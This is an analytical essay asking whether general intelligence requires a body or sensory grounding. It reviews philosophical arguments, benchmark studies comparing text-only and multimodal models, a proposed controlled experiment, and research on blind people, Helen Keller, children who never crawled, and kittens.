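*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes an argument about scientific discovery. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on its theorem-proving system AlphaProof, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. If rain wets streets and it is raining, the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days with wet streets. Abduction guesses an explanation for something surprising, such as a burst pipe when one street is wet on a dry day.

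Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. His evidence is a case study of how Einstein arrived at general relativity. When Einstein started in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on a supposed planet, Vulcan. Experiments had also shown to one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches its response to gravity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, so induction could not have produced the theory. Deduction could not have either, because it only works out the consequences of existing axioms.

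Zahavy argues that Einstein got his axioms by imagining physical sensations. Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also pictured a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. The physicist would see released objects drop to the floor exactly as they do on Earth and could not tell the two situations apart, so Einstein guessed that acceleration and gravity were equivalent. Zahavy calls this embodied simulation. To give machines something similar, he proposes interactive world models such as DeepMind's Genie, in which an agent can intervene, for instance by cutting a lift's cable, and see the result. He considers systems that only generate video inadequate because they don't let anyone change the conditions.

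Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, which makes his prediction unusually specific. He predicts that language models will keep solving problems within existing frameworks but will not originate new physical principles where existing data don't require them. He says mathematics also requires the leap, but that it starts there from formal systems rather than the physical world. AI proofs are therefore much better evidence about whether models can make leaps than about whether they need bodies. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes to new mathematical content but leaves open whether each is really abduction.

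*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), one of several replies to the paper, objects that the argument does not fit the physicist Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in discrete packets, which nobody has ever felt. It accepts that embodiment may be enough for abduction, as Einstein's lift suggests, but denies that it is always necessary, because a model can work with symbols that people have already grounded. It also cites another critic's point that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only possible one.

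Einstein's example is even weaker support for the claim that thinking itself requires a body. He never stood in the accelerating box but imagined it from memories of ordinary weight and falling. At most, the story shows that a thinker must once have had physical experience. Zahavy's remedy would not require robots either, since his agent could practise in a simulation.

A direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it proposed the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1907 than today's models learn from. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) takes a more practical approach, measuring how often a model completes a pattern in the standard way when that completion is provably excluded. Such a test can show whether models make conceptual leaps, and it doesn't presuppose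 any theory of where those leaps come from.

### Why adding pictures and sound might fail

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a June 2025 essay in The Gradient, that multimodal models do not answer Harnad or LeCun, even though they learn from more than words. He begins by defining AGI to include physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. That commits him to the physical-work reading, and a reader who defines AGI by cognitive tasks can reject this part of his case without disputing any facts.

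Spiegel's claims about how models learn don't depend on the definition. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal states. Some people took this as a sign that language models also build a model of the world. Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves fixes the whole board, whereas no description in words fixes the whole physical world. The network also hadn't learned the game exactly. One of its rules was roughly that square B4 is empty if nobody played it before A4, which isn't true in every game. He suspects that language models similarly rely on large collections of shortcuts. They might reject "the fridge is in the apple" because of rules about which words go together, without understanding size.

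Spiegel expects the same weakness in models that combine text, images and robot actions. Engineers usually train separate components for each kind of data and then join them, which he argues cuts the connections between seeing, reading and moving. He also argues that training on the finished products of human thought teaches a model existing concepts but not how to form new ones. He therefore predicts that scaling up multimodal models is "sure to fail in the near term" to produce a human-level AGI capable of sensorimotor reasoning, motion planning and social coordination. He proposes training a single system through interaction with its environment, so that its ways of handling images and words would emerge together.

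Shortcuts should break when circumstances change, so a model that relies on them should do well on familiar physical problems and badly on altered ones. If the gap between the two keeps narrowing as models grow, his account becomes less likely. His main prediction is hard to test because "the near term" has no end date. Moreover, joining separately trained components is an engineering choice, and a better design might need no body.

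### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues against a premise that many of these arguments share, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his arguments work equally well against the view that thought requires bodily action. Thomas Aquinas held an early version of the premise, that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, but he made an exception for angels.

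Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. At first it thinks only about arithmetic, and it proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this seems contradictory. He holds that what is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a reason to reject the inference, so he considers theories that might provide one. On one theory, sensory experience partly makes up every concept. On others, all thought depends on links to the environment, on the body or on movement. He finds it plausible that some thought depends on each of these things, but much less plausible that all thought does. The concept "red" may require the experience of red, but it is hard to see why the concept "two" would require any sensory experience.

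A pure thinker could also think about itself, logic, causes and the possible laws of an outside world. But it would not fully grasp red, pain, loudness, dancing or riding a bicycle. It probably could not think about a particular person such as Barack Obama, or about space as people perceive it. Language would remove some of these limits. Someone who learns Obama's name from people whose use of it traces back to him can think about him, much as people think about historical figures they never met.

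Chalmers calls his arguments far from conclusive, and conceivability is a weak guide to what engineers can build. He does not claim that language models think, and he believes that a human born without any senses would almost certainly never develop thought. But if his arguments are right, the lack of a body does not by itself rule out thinking.

Contrary to LeCun's prediction, Chalmers expects that two powerful enough models, one trained on images and the other on the same information written out as text, will perform about equally well on written questions. He notes that GPT-4 scored much the same on standardised exams with and without its training on images. The model trained on images might gain a fuller concept of red, but that need not help it answer the questions. On this view, the form of the information doesn't matter, so a body would help only by supplying information that nobody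 has written down or recorded.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a body, a position between those of Chalmers and Harnad. They define intelligence by four properties, which are prediction, motivation, learning from experience and understanding causes. They think prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict without it, but that motivation and learning from experience do, because a system that only tracks patterns has no basis for treating one state as better than another. In their view, understanding causes also requires interaction, so that an agent can change something and observe the result. As evidence that software can learn through interaction, they cite programs that reached superhuman level at chess and Go by trial and error.

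Their argument has a gap, because success at chess, which has a clear goal, fixed rules and immediate feedback, does not show that any digital environment is rich enough to produce the breadth of human intelligence. They answer that the low bandwidth of digital environments is a practical constraint rather than a theoretical one. That may be enough to refute a claim about what is possible in principle, but it is less help to a forecaster, who wants to know whether anyone will build a rich enough environment before robots make it unnecessary.

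They make the risky prediction that a program that only manipulates symbols, without interaction, could not generalise beyond its training. If a model that had never received feedback from any environment generalised beyond its training in every domain, they would be wrong about grounding even though they were right about bodies.

### The predictions together

*What General Intelligence Requires* makes five predictions and, unusually, names for each one a family of benchmarks and a result that would disconfirm it. None of the predictions below has a date, so Ma and Narayanan's predictions can never strictly fail.

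| Source | What should happen if the argument is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad and French | Questions about sensory and practical life expose software that has no such experience | Software withstands long, expert questioning of this kind |
| Fellous and colleagues | No disembodied system becomes an agreed case of general intelligence | One does |
| LeCun, as reported by IT之家 | Text-only models stay below human level however much they read | A text-only model matches people across cognitive tasks |
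| *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* | Language models keep failing simple physical and spatial problems while their abstract reasoning improves | The failures disappear without sensory training |
| Zahavy | Language models originate no new physical principles where existing theory fits the data | One does so without an interactive simulation |
| Spiegel | Larger multimodal models still can't cope with unfamiliar physical problems | They repair, untie and cook in conditions they have never met |
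| Chalmers | Senses add little to performance on written questions when the information is the same | Models with senses keep a clear lead on such questions |
| Ma and Narayanan | Agents that act and learn in rich digital environments can become generally intelligent | Such agents stall while embodied ones with similar resources keep improving |

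## Experiments on models trained with and without sensory data

LeCun and Chalmers disagree about whether a model trained on sensory data as well as text would answer written questions better than one trained on text alone. Engineers can test this by training two models that differ only in their data, a comparison nobody can make with children. Few groups have trained such a pair. Many studies instead compare a company's older text-only model with its newer multimodal one, which usually has other advantages too.

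Almost all of these experiments concern seeing rather than acting, so they give only indirect evidence about whether general intelligence needs a body. If training on pictures greatly improved a model's general reasoning, it would be more plausible that a body would improve it further. If pictures add little, anyone who claims a body is necessary has to explain why acting would add so much more.

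### Rating words as people do

Missing sensory experience may show up in how models treat the meanings of words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated. One group of 829 people had judged properties such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture each word is. Another group of 3,500 had judged how much they experience what the word refers to through each of six senses (the sixth is the sense of the body's own internal state) and through movements of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to two text-only models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and to two that had also learned from images, GPT-4 and Gemini. The models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the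 researchers asked instead how much human beings experience each thing.

They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. There was no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory properties (four models on seven properties), 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having moved. Only the second explanation would support a need for a body.

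Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4's ratings matched people's more closely than GPT-3.5's did, and the gain was largest for the properties that people's ratings tie most closely to sight, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of this tie explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the gains between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini.

However, OpenAI and Google disclose little about how they trained these models, which Xu and colleagues list as a key limitation. Two of the study's results also point to causes other than images. On taste, GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people far less than they agreed with each other, while GPT-4 agreed with them about as much. Yet people's ratings show almost no link between taste and sight. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, also did about as well as GPT-4. The four main models date from 2023, so their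 exact scores are out of date.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave text-only models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them name the thing described. Meta's LLaMA3-70B got 80 per cent right after one worked example and 89 per cent after 24. The team then used the model's internal representations of objects to predict human judgements. In one test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The representations predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an older method based on word statistics and 33 per cent for guessing. A model trained only on text had therefore learned part of what makes objects seem alike to people looking at them.

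Newer models still differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or associations of each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and plain word association) and compared how often each noun produced each kind of answer in models and in people. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled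 each other much more than they resembled people.

The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked for ratings. On 751 nouns and 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to touch or emotion, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely.

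The low correlation with people's associations is hard to count as a failure, because free association has no right answers. Someone who links "art" with museums rather than awe is no worse at physics or planning, and an AGI could easily have its own associations. A low correlation is therefore about as likely whether or not general intelligence needs a body. The gap also appeared in models that can process images, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so training on images had not closed it.

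### Questions that people answer from experience

Tests with right answers are more informative. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. The questions include which of four fruits has the roughest skin, whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and whether your elbows are above your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Every question is in words, so models without vision can take the test. Graduate students answered 86 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

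The useful part of the study is its matched pairs, each made up of a text-only model and a multimodal model that engineers built by adding vision to it. Four pairs took this test, and the multimodal model scored higher in all four, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points and by 2.3 on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that vision gave no clear advantage, but a small benefit fits these results as well as no benefit does.

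Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92 per cent on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88 per cent for people. On visual questions it scored 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for people. If models fell short because they lacked senses, they should have done worst on the senses they lacked, not best. The hardest visual questions required turning a digit, folding a rectangle or following the position of a limb, and multimodal models struggled with them as the other models did. This looks like a weakness in reasoning about space rather than a lack of sensory knowledge.

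After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on text questions from their set, its score rose from 58 to 79 per cent. On the three hardest kinds of spatial question it still averaged only 67 per cent, compared with 91 for people. The same training did not significantly improve the smaller Qwen2 models.

The study's other test is less convincing. It brought the total to over 1,700 questions and 30 models, and checked whether a model's internal representation of a sensory adjective lay closer to a synonym than to an antonym. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest, with 72 per cent. But when BERT is asked to fill the gap in a sentence about what kind of birds hummingbirds are, its top answer is "largest", so a model can score well on this test with very little knowledge of the world.

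Strong reasoning can also make up for a lack of sight. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYX*, collected 3,000 physics problems with realistic pictures. They gave multimodal models the pictures and text-only models captions written by GPT-4o. On open-ended questions, the text-only DeepSeek-R1 solved 51 per cent, the best multimodal model, o4-mini, solved 46, and GPT-4o itself solved 33. Physics students solved 76 to 79 per cent. The order reversed on multiple-choice questions, with 87 per cent for o4-mini and 63 for DeepSeek-R1, so the ranking depends on the question format. Because DeepSeek-R1 relied on GPT-4o's captions, its success shows that one system can handle perception while another reasons, which gives some support to the view that cognition and perception are separable.

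Benchmarks can also hide the value of vision. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that the text-only GPT-OSS-120B scored 45 per cent on VideoMME, a test of video understanding, without the videos. Two older multimodal models that were given the videos scored 40 and 41 per cent. Many of the questions could be answered from their wording alone. A test like that can't show much about what watching adds, so any fair comparison must first check how well a model does without the videos.

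### Training on images from the start

In Yang and colleagues' pairs, vision was added after the language model had learned most of what it knew, perhaps too late to shape how it reasons. Spiegel raises a similar objection to separately trained components. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by mixing images with text from the beginning of training. They gave each model 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion more tokens of images and accompanying text from the web. They trained models of six sizes, the largest of which uses three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) for each token.

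Models trained with and without images had about the same average scores on 16 general tests, including mathematics, coding and common sense. But on mazes and maps described entirely in words, the models that had seen images did better, and their lead grew with size. This lead could have come from the extra text in the captions and articles that accompanied the images.

In October 2026 the same group addressed that possibility in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026). They kept every word and replaced each image with blank filler of the same length. The two models in each pair had the same design and training budget and read the same text in the same order. They differed only in whether they were given real images or filler. The researchers then tested both on written questions.

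The two versions again did about equally well on general language tests. On 15 tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.3 per cent when trained with the images and 39.9 per cent when trained with blanks. The version trained with images scored higher at five of the six model sizes, by 3.6 points for the second-smallest model, about 1.2 for two of the middle ones and 4.4 for the largest. Model size had a much larger effect. Among the models trained with blanks, the spatial score rose from 15 per cent for the smallest to 40 per cent for the largest.

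Images helped most consistently with keeping track of where things are, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. They gave little consistent help with geometry or everyday physical common sense, where LeCun's argument implies they should. In block stacking, the model trained on blanks often stopped before it had made enough moves. The model trained on images finished more towers, but it also attempted about twice as many forbidden moves, such as picking up a block with another on top of it. It seems to have learned more from images about the arrangement to aim for than about which moves are possible. Acting might be a better way to learn which moves are possible, though the experiment did not test that.

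This is the cleanest comparison so far, but the models are small by current standards, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. It also doesn't quite test Chalmers's prediction, because he assumed that both models would get the same information, and the blanks removed some of it.

The result should change confidence in the necessity claim only slightly. The researcher in the earlier example, who gives the claim a 40 per cent chance, might think that a small spatial gain with no general gain was 50 per cent likely if the claim is true and 60 per cent likely if it is false. Her confidence in the claim would then fall to 36 per cent, and her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 would rise from 50 to 52 per cent.

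*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared a model trained on text alone with one trained on 520 billion tokens of text and another 520 billion of video, captioned images and action data. The additional data barely affected language ability, but it did help the model answer questions about images after both models had received further training on that task. The study pooled the action data with the video and images, so the comparison can't isolate what the actions contributed.

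### Removing the visual part of a model

Scores alone don't show whether a multimodal model uses anything it learned from pictures when it reasons about words. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with a five-step method that interferes with the model while it runs. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

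1. Average the points that the model produces for text, and separately average those it produces for images. The line between the two averages gives a direction, v, that distinguishes text from images.
2. Give the model a question that contains only words.
3. At chosen layers, remove from each point h whatever lies along v, leaving everything else alone:

   new h = h − α (h · v) v

One experiment removes the part of a multimodal model's internal state h that lies along a direction v, replacing h with h − α(h · v)v. Here v has length one, and h · v measures how far h extends along it. Setting α to one removes that part completely, while a smaller α removes some of it. For example, if v pointed east and h were three steps east and four steps north, setting α to one would leave h four steps north. The experiment compares accuracy before and after the removal on spatial tasks, such as following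 a route described in words, and symbolic tasks, such as working out whether a logical expression is true. The removal is repeated with random directions, to check that the damage isn't what any interference would cause, and in text-only models related to the multimodal one.

In Chameleon-7B, a multimodal model from Meta, removing the direction at one early layer cut accuracy at following routes by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of the 101 random directions that Zhang and colleagues tried had a comparable effect. Restoring some of the removed information at the next layer recovered 8 of the lost points. In LLaMA-7B, a related text-only model, the same removal lowered route accuracy by only 2 points. Chameleon apparently came to depend on this direction through its training on images.

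Alibaba's Qwen models gave a different result. Zhang and colleagues took the direction from a multimodal version and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained only on text. Performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on symbolic ones. The text-only model was already using something similar for spatial reasoning, and images had strengthened a structure that can form from text alone.

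The method has limitations. The standard procedure worked in nine of the ten model versions, and the tenth needed a direction calculated differently. In BAGEL, a model that also generates images, removing the direction cut the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 54 points, so the damage wasn't confined to spatial reasoning. More important for the necessity claim, removing something a model relies on doesn't show that another model would need it.

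### Learning new physical rules from video

A general intelligence should also be able to learn a new pattern by watching. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested this with simulated collisions that break the laws of physics. In one scenario, only red objects can pass through others. In another, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and continues at the same speed. The models received three example videos with questions and answers, then the first frame of a new collision, and had to predict the outcome.

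With ordinary physics, several of the 13 open multimodal models reached close to 100 per cent accuracy after three examples. Most did worse in the altered worlds. When Sreekumar and Boddeti removed the questions and answers and left only the videos, accuracy fell sharply for almost every model. When they kept the text but replaced the videos with frames from unrelated ones, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87 per cent of cases. The models were mostly copying patterns in the written answers, the kind of shortcut Spiegel expected.

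Commercial models had trouble too. Given two examples, GPT-4.1 mini was right 5 per cent of the time when the moving object kept going at the same speed, compared with 74 per cent under ordinary physics. Gemini 2 Flash mastered some of the altered worlds but was right only 11 per cent of the time when red objects could pass through others.

The strongest models have since become much better at learning from video. *ICLWorld* (2026) tested agents on computer and robot tasks that depended on new rules, which were taught either in text or by a video demonstration. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra learned about equally well both ways. Their text and video scores differed by no more than two points in the computer tasks and by two and four points in the robot tasks. The four weaker agents did better with text in the computer tasks, by 6 points on average. The two benchmarks are too different for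 a direct comparison, but the weakness that Sreekumar and Boddeti found no longer looks like a fixed limit of multimodal models. The agents learned the rules while working, not during training, so the result doesn't show what sort of training produced the ability.

### An experiment that separates acting from watching

Someone who thinks an AI needs a body to learn general intelligence could accept every result above, because none of these comparisons isolates the effect of acting and seeing what happens. For example, a model trained on a photograph of a spilled glass has not tipped the glass itself. A direct test would compare models trained on equal budgets of text, video or their own actions.

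All the models would share a design and begin with the same large body of text. They would then receive one of four kinds of additional training, using the same amount of computing power:

| Group | Additional training | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More ordinary text | Whether anything beyond text is useful |
| Transcript | Written descriptions of what happened to the acting model | Whether the information matters, whatever its form |
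| Video | The acting model's own video, with no control over it | Whether seeing is enough |
| Action | A simulated body that the model controls | Whether choosing actions adds anything |

The video group has to see exactly what the acting group sees. Otherwise the acting group might do better simply because its surroundings were more interesting. A classic experiment controlled for this by pairing a kitten that walked with one that was carried past the same scenes. A second video group could also receive the acting group's commands, which would separate the effect of knowing which action caused an event from the effect of choosing the action.

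The tests have to be outside robotics, since a model that has practised with a body should be better at controlling one. They would include written questions about everyday physical situations, planning, working out causes and learning unfamiliar rules, along with mathematics, programming and other non-physical work. The researchers would keep the questions secret and discard any that a model can answer from the wording alone. They would also test every model without its body. If the model trained to act through a body still did better than the others, the body would have mattered for learning but not for thinking.

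If the acting model did best, that would not be enough to show that a body is necessary. Models might only learn faster by acting, and the text group might catch up with ten times the data. The researchers would therefore have to run the experiment with several model sizes and amounts of training, as Wu and colleagues did with images. If a body is necessary for learning, the other groups should level off while the acting group continues to improve. If all the groups improve and the gap between them closes, a body is helpful but not necessary.

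A model trained by acting in a simulator could fail to outperform one trained on text because the simulator was crude, with cups that don't spill and cloth that doesn't fold. Both sides of the debate would have to agree beforehand that the simulator was good enough. They would also have to agree on what counts as equal computing resources, since running a simulation uses computing power that reading doesn't. The simplest way is to match the computing power used for training and report the amount used for the simulation separately.

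Existing experiments cover parts of this design. *More Than Seeing* has the matched training, the range of sizes and the written tests, but its only sensory data are still images. *Beyond Language Modeling* includes video and action data, but it doesn't separate the two, and its model learned from a prepared dataset instead of choosing its own actions. Roboticists have pretrained robots on video of people, but that shows how well watching prepares a machine to act, which is the reverse of the comparison needed here.

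The full experiment would be more useful to a forecaster than any of the studies above. The researcher from the earlier example might think the acting group has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a lasting, widening lead if the necessity claim is true, since the simulator could be poor, and a 15 per cent chance if it is false. If she saw such a lead, her confidence in the claim would rise from 40 to 73 per cent, and her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 would fall from 50 to 34 per cent. If she saw none, those figures would be 24 and 58 per cent.

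## People who grew up with limited senses or movement

Researchers cannot raise children on matched amounts of text, video and action, but they can study people who grew up without sight, hearing or the ability to move around. If general intelligence depended heavily on one of these abilities, people who grew up without it should have lasting gaps in their understanding. People born blind are generally intelligent, which already casts doubt on LeCun's arithmetic, so researchers have looked for gaps that ordinary conversation would not reveal.

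### What people born blind know about seeing

The philosopher John Locke supposed that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think yellow was a texture. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her collaborators have tested how much people blind from birth know about light and colour.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Some verbs described looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and others described light, touch, sound or movement. The researchers compared each group's average ratings with those of 266 other sighted people who had rated pairs online. For verbs of looking, the correlation with the online ratings was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of light, it was 0.93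 and 0.91. Like sighted people, the blind participants separated quick looks from long ones and steady lights from flickering ones.

Someone might produce such ratings just by noticing which words occur together. Bedny and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because blind people also define these verbs sensibly and use the same brain regions as sighted people to draw inferences from sentences about seeing. In a later study by the same group, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, an area of the left temporal lobe responded to verbs like "sparkle" about equally in 21 blind and 22 sighted people. However, *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes research in which blind adults' brains responded differently to "rainbow" than to "rain", which they can feel, and differently again to the abstract word "freedom".

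Colours are harder to learn second-hand than shapes or textures. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so the blind participants should have done best on it if they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that its breast is red.

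In a 2021 study of 20 blind and 19 sighted adults, Judy Kim, Bedny and others found that the blind participants were less likely to know an object's usual colour but reasoned about colour in the same way as the sighted ones. Barratt (2021) describes the study in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and two books not to. They also reasoned the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, picks out the study's most telling mistake, which was that some blind participants thought polar bears were black and explained that this helped them absorb heat. They were wrong about the fur, but their explanation was reasonable, and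 polar bears do have black skin underneath.

The group has since added a language model to the comparison. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy tale book more colours than an instruction manual, and for similar reasons. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only, though Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images. Its estimates correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5.

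Language carries a lot of information about how things look, even for a learner who can't see. But the blind adults' judgements were closer to those of sighted people than GPT-4's were, though they had heard only a tiny fraction of the words it was trained on. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that people reason about why a maker would want an object to be colourful, while a model with a vast memory may not need to. Blind people have also handled books and toys all their lives, and the study can't show how much that helped.

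### Helen Keller and the water pump

Helen Keller, the American writer, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. In *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg columnist notes that people often cite Keller's education as evidence that language is the best route to machines as intelligent as humans. The columnist draws the opposite conclusion, because Keller's breakthrough connected a word to a physical sensation.

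Helen Keller described how she learned her first words in a chapter of her autobiography that the American Foundation for the Blind reproduces online. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in March 1887, when Keller was six, and began spelling words into her hand. Keller soon learned to copy "doll", "pin", "hat" and "cup", but she was only moving her fingers "in monkey-like imitation" and did not know that words existed. Several weeks later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a water spout and spelled "water" into the other. Keller suddenly understood that the finger movements meant the cool liquid running over her hand. She learned many more words that day.

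Thorbecke's reading is fair, since before the pump Keller was in much the same position as Harnad's learner with a Chinese dictionary, and a sensation got her out of it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Keller had already felt plenty of things while someone spelled their names. Sullivan had spelled "doll" while Keller had a doll in her lap, and had tried "mug" and "water" earlier on the day of the pump. By her own account, Keller first discovered at the pump that everything has a name.

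Keller could also see and hear for her first nineteen months. In *The Story of My Life*, she reports that she walked on her first birthday and could say "water" before her illness, and that she kept making the sound "wah-wah" for it until she learned to spell the word. This early experience may have prepared her for what happened at the pump, which she was recalling as an adult. Her case shows that someone can build a rich intellectual life on touch, smell, taste and language, but not that a child who had never seen or heard could do the same. It is also better evidence about sensing than about acting, since someone else was holding her hand under the water.

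### Children who never crawled

Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, are better evidence than Stephen Hawking's case, which can't show whether moving around matters early in life. Those with type 2, the intermediate form, can sit up but never crawl or walk.

*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews three studies of children aged between 20 months and about three years who had never moved around alone, even in a motorised wheelchair. Each study compared them with healthy children of the same age on skills that moving around might be expected to teach.

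| Participants with the disease | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Find an object under one of several cups after the tray holding them has turned half a circle | No difference from healthy children |
| 14 | Find an object after the experimenter has moved it, out of sight, among three places | Better than healthy children |
| 12, all French-speaking | Understand and use words for spatial relations | Equal at understanding, better at using |

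In the language study, the children's lead was clearest for "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions for young children. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière consider two explanations. Children who cannot fetch a toy have to tell an adult exactly where it is, so they get more practice with spatial words. They may also watch their surroundings more closely. In the three-place search, the children with muscle weakness were slower than healthy children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second. Weakness would have slowed them on both trials, so they were probably spending longer on the problem in the first.

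The samples are tiny, and Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière warn that the brain of a child with this disease may develop differently from a typical one. The children could still look around, handle things and reach for the right cup. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that spatial understanding requires walking or crawling, but we can infer little from them about a child who could not act at all.

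Children with type 1, the more severe form, come closer to that case because they never sit unaided, but the evidence about them is much weaker. Without treatment, most die within two years. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review from 2019, found that researchers had used tests too varied to compare easily, and recommended testing type 1 children with eye-tracking equipment. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (2024) describes two children who did have intellectual impairments. The impairments may be unrelated to their lack of movement, since a disease that often leaves infants dependent on ventilators could harm the brain in other ways.

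### Kittens and babies that move themselves

The best-known evidence that self-produced movement matters comes from the kitten experiment mentioned earlier, which Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in a lit carousel in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements pulled along the other, which could not walk, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a solid surface just beneath one side and an apparent drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but the carried ones did not seem to notice it. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop normal visual skills.

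Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues asked whether the carried kittens had been bored. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Kittens given the same amount of light but nothing interesting to watch did not. If Walk was right, the carried kittens of 1963 failed more from a lack of attention than from a lack of movement, which fits the explanation that the children with muscular atrophy did well because they watched closely. Even on Held and Hein's interpretation, the carried kittens had failed to learn one visual skill, and nobody tested their intelligence more broadly.

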